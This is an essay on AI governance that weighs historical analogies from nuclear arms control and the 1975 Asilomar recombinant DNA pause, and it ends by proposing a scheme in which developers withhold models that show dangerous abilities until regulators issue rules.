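The speed of AI progress is harder to allow for. The IAEA had existed for 34 years when it discovered the extent of Iraq's secret programme and began to write stronger rules. NIH took about two and a half years to revise guidelines that its director thought needed revision after six months. A compute threshold for AI may go out of date in little more than a year, so regulators can't rely on a weak institution to learn slowly from its mistakes.

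Preparation becomes more valuable, though. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) urges specialists to do the technical work on verification now, even if a political opportunity seems unlikely, and to settle tedious questions of definition. An agreement to limit training runs, for example, is of little use until both sides agree on what counts as training.

Governments also can't rely on an obvious signal that a rival has pulled ahead. In 1949, American and British weather aircraft used paper filters to collect radioactive traces of the first Soviet nuclear test, and some senior officials in Washington still didn't believe the test had happened. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* argues that nothing like those filters is likely to exist when someone first deploys superintelligence.

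The last difference is that no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement on the danger of AI. Several authors in Hatz's review doubt, for this reason, that an IAEA for AI is feasible. Without such a shock, governments are less likely to consider plans as ambitious as those of 1946. But even Hiroshima did not quickly lead to agreement on controls. The Baruch Plan failed less than a year and a half later, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took 23 years. Nearly everyone agreed that the bomb was terrible, but they still disagreed about who should give up what. The recombinant DNA pause and the warning about mirror life are good evidence that specialists can act without a disaster, at least when they lose little by stopping.

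No single event may ever settle the argument about AI. CISAC's *Today’s AI Threat* suggests that AI's threat is more like nuclear winter than nuclear war, and warns that equating it with a nuclear attack encourages all-or-nothing thinking. The nuclear winter comparison suits harms that build up gradually, but it fits catastrophic misuse less well because an attack with an engineered virus could be sudden and obvious.

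### What the critics would do instead

Klyman and Piliero would focus more on what states do with AI than on who has it. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi pledged not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks, though neither could stop the other from acquiring the tools to do so. The Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union restricted how their forces behaved near each other, so it did not become obsolete when the ships changed. Klyman and Piliero suggest that the United States and China could similarly agree to limit the use of AI in influence operations, or warn each other before large training runs.

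Such promises suit states, which have something to lose if a relationship breaks down. Even between states they may not last. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the 2015 pledge. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how little a promise about conduct can achieve when nobody is allowed to check that it is kept. Terrorist groups make no such promises, and against a small group planning mass murder, rules about conduct mostly mean punishment afterwards, so it still matters who can get the most dangerous abilities and materials.

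Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel whose members control materials that outsiders need and supply them only for peaceful uses. A cartel fails if outsiders can get the goods elsewhere. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, and a few companies dominate their design and production. But smugglers have reportedly taken many of them into China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better methods reduce the number of chips needed. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that export controls can delay a technology's spread but can't prevent it. They would rather build on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for a technology that many countries already have.

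The contrast between scarce uranium and plentiful computing is one of degree. A commenter on the essay, who reports having worked on non-proliferation agreements in the 1970s and 1980s, objects that control over nuclear materials "has long been lost", since nine countries have weapons. But few people would call the nuclear regime useless for that reason. Aviation standards work largely because airlines don't want their planes to crash. An attacker has no such interest, so these standards don't solve the problem of misuse.

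Horowitz and Kahn also point out that a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. CNAS (2025) likewise objects to comparing AI with the Manhattan Project or a moon landing, because AI has no clear endpoint. These points hold for most uses of AI, but misuse can have a threshold even when ability improves smoothly. If a group must complete ten steps to make a pathogen, it may still fail with a model that helps with nine, and a slightly better model may be enough for it to succeed.

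Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, accepts part of the nuclear comparison. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone. Gibbons sees the heads of AI companies as holding similarly concentrated power, because they can release models that might eventually harm millions of people, though less directly, through misuse by others. The comparison is still useful because many Americans already dislike leaving a nuclear launch to one person, and members of Congress have proposed limits.

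Gibbons thinks other nuclear comparisons are leading policy in the wrong direction. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for advanced AI. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". People who think of AI this way are likely to focus on beating a rival before they consider how to control the danger. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. That fits Gibbons's concern about company heads, since a national law could limit their discretion without a treaty.

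### Hatz's defence of imperfect comparisons

Hatz accepts most of the differences but argues that an analogy can be useful even if it does not provide an institution to copy. Hatz reviews 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history, and finds that many use that history for concepts, warnings or a wider range of options.

Under mutual assured destruction, each Cold War superpower had reason not to attack because the other could destroy it in return. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt this idea into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which countries don't seek dominance through AI because rivals could sabotage the AI systems they would need. Stafford and colleagues combine models of arms races and patent races, and find that investment in safety can sometimes increase risk because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

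A historical case can offer a useful warning about AI even if it resembles AI too little to be a model to copy. A government could copy the IAEA only if AI had something like uranium to inspect. The Baruch Plan's lesson, that a rival will reject a scheme that makes one country's lead permanent, applies wherever a rival has the same fear. Hatz also describes a study by Jeffrey Ding of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that sharing more complex safety technology took more trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. An AI company asked to share its safeguards with a competitor would have the same worry.

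History can widen the options. Serious officials once proposed that an international body should own every uranium mine, which makes a similar proposal for computing power harder to dismiss as naive. Klyman and Piliero note that the United States shared permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, with the Soviet Union. They suggest that America and China should likewise share safety technology for AI.

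Hatz included only studies that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, and scholars who thought the comparison useless had little reason to write such a study. The review is therefore good evidence of how scholars use the analogy, but it can't show that the analogy has improved policy. Having more policy options isn't always better, since the precedent of the Manhattan Project also makes it easier to propose a race for AI.

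### Few cases, and mostly famous ones

Eight cases are too few to support a firm rule. Even if a type of control had held in eight independent cases, its true failure rate could still be as high as 31 per cent, because a control that fails that often would hold in all eight about one time in twenty (0.69^8 ≈ 0.05). The cases in the table aren't independent, since three concern nuclear weapons and the US government appears in nearly all of them. If they amount to only four independent cases, that upper limit rises to 53 per cent.

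People also tend to choose cases that suit their conclusion. Klyman and Piliero mention a list of 55 analogies for AI, so an advocate of almost any policy can find one that fits. Tooze suspects that popular comparisons also console people. The Cold War ended without a nuclear war, and anyone who compares AI with the arms race implicitly assumes a similar outcome.

Nobody can rerun history without a given control to see what difference it made. Hatz notes that Ord acknowledges such limits in his work, as do Zaidi and Dafoe in theirs.

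Secrecy can make efforts to restrain a technology look more successful than they were, or less. A historian writing in 1985 could have counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, because the Soviet weapons programme was still secret. Successes can also be hard to see, because a weapon nobody builds leaves little evidence. Suppose governments tried to restrain 40 technologies and succeeded with 20. If historians know of 18 failures but only five successes, restraint will seem to work 22 per cent of the time instead of 50.

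One partial remedy is to study technologies that states could have pursued but didn't. Governments considered or began more than 30 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union dropped radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust, although an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Edward Teller's proposed 10-gigaton bomb never got past the planning stage, and the nuclear-powered aircraft was too risky and expensive.

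These examples show that technologies that could be built sometimes are not. But the list is biased, because it was compiled by searching for restraint. A fairer test would start from a complete set, such as every weapon a defence ministry considered in one decade, and count how many the ministry built. The reasons for stopping also varied. Some projects were too expensive or duplicated an existing weapon, and others ended because of rivalries between officials. Restraint was easier when a technology needed years of work before it became useful, and when a single institution controlled it. AI, by contrast, earns money at every stage, and many organisations develop it.

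### How leaders misuse history

Leaders can go wrong even with a well-documented case. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong argues that comparisons with the Korean War shaped American officials' decisions about Vietnam in 1965, and were not just used to justify them. The comparison suggested that the United States should fight but avoid provoking China. George Ball, a senior diplomat, set out in detail how the two wars differed, but failed to change the policy.

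*Thinking in Time* (1986), by Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, describes a false alarm. In 1976 a soldier in New Jersey died of swine flu, and health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people. No pandemic came, and officials stopped the programme after some of those vaccinated developed a rare form of paralysis. Before the programme began, an adviser named Russell Alexander had asked what new evidence would change his colleagues' minds about mass vaccination, but he never got a proper answer.

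Neustadt and May recommend Alexander's question to anyone making a decision. A supporter of inspecting data centres, for instance, could say in advance that they would rethink the policy if a small group trained a dangerous model on a few hundred chips. Neustadt and May also advise leaders to separate what they know from what they presume, and to list differences as well as similarities before using a comparison.

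### Does AI need its own Asilomar?

The biologists' pause became a popular model for AI in autumn 2026. On 5 October, a reader's letter in Newsday's *Musings* (2026) asked AI companies and scientists to organise a meeting like Asilomar. Later that month, Fountain (2026) asked in *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety* whether AI leaders could follow the biologists' example. Fountain described the difficulty as a collective action problem, in which nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does.

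Experts have already met at Asilomar to discuss AI, so the call for AI to have "its own Asilomar" has been fulfilled if it asks only for a meeting there. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar that produced 23 principles for AI. On 8 and 9 April 2026 more than 100 experts met there to discuss AI in nuclear and biological security. The organisers then published *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026). The conference secretariat adopted the 2026 principles on the basis of the discussions, so they did not commit the participants to stop anything.

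People who make the claim presumably want what came with the original meeting, which was a halt that scientists observed and rules that replaced it. That requires several conditions:

| The claim assumes that | Situation in late 2026 | Does this hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The people who would have to stop can meet and agree | A few companies lead, but makers of open-weight models are close behind | Partly |
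| They can name the dangerous work in advance | Developers test for dangerous abilities, but often only once a model exists | Partly |
| They can afford to wait | Companies and investors have staked a great deal on the next models | No |
| Others would notice a breach | Companies can train in secret, and few outsiders can check | Mostly not |
| Someone can turn the agreement into rules | Governments can, each for the companies under its own law | Partly |
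| The precautions suit the danger | Containment may stop an escape, but not a customer's misuse of a released model | Not for misuse |

The third condition needs qualifying, because some of the biologists had a commercial interest in the research. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that Cohen and Boyer applied for a patent on their technique in 1974, the year of the letter. Both signed the letter. A commercial interest therefore doesn't rule out a pause, but no company in 1974 depended on selling the results of the experiments the biologists gave up.

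The narrow agenda of the 1975 conference probably also made agreement easier. A 2025 summit marking its fiftieth anniversary took up a much wider range of issues and led to 27 separate appeals, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. Bossu (2025), in *The Asilomar 2025 conference, a pipe dream*, complains that the participants failed to produce a joint statement.

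*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, to decide how fast AI should develop. This would answer the complaint that experts and companies are deciding for everyone else. But the assembly would need some way to make companies obey. NIH had enforcement power in 1976, which an assembly independent of governments would lack.

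A defensible version of the claim is that the companies that train the most capable models, and the governments that regulate them, should agree in advance on a short list of dangerous abilities. If tests find one in a new model, the developer should withhold that model for a fixed period and let outside evaluators confirm that it has done so. A regulator should issue binding rules before the period ends.

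This version asks companies to delay one product instead of stopping all their research, so they lose less by waiting, and binding rules would assure each company that its competitors face the same delay. It relies on evaluators, where the biologists relied on publication. It also deals with misuse more directly, because it withholds the model from customers until there are rules about who may use it and for what.

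The delay would not control open-weight models from developers outside the agreement. If those models stay only about four months behind the leaders, a longer delay would do little unless their makers joined. Supporters should also answer Alexander's question before they start. They should change their minds if users keep discovering dangerous abilities that the tests missed, or if outsiders regularly release equally capable models before the delay ends.
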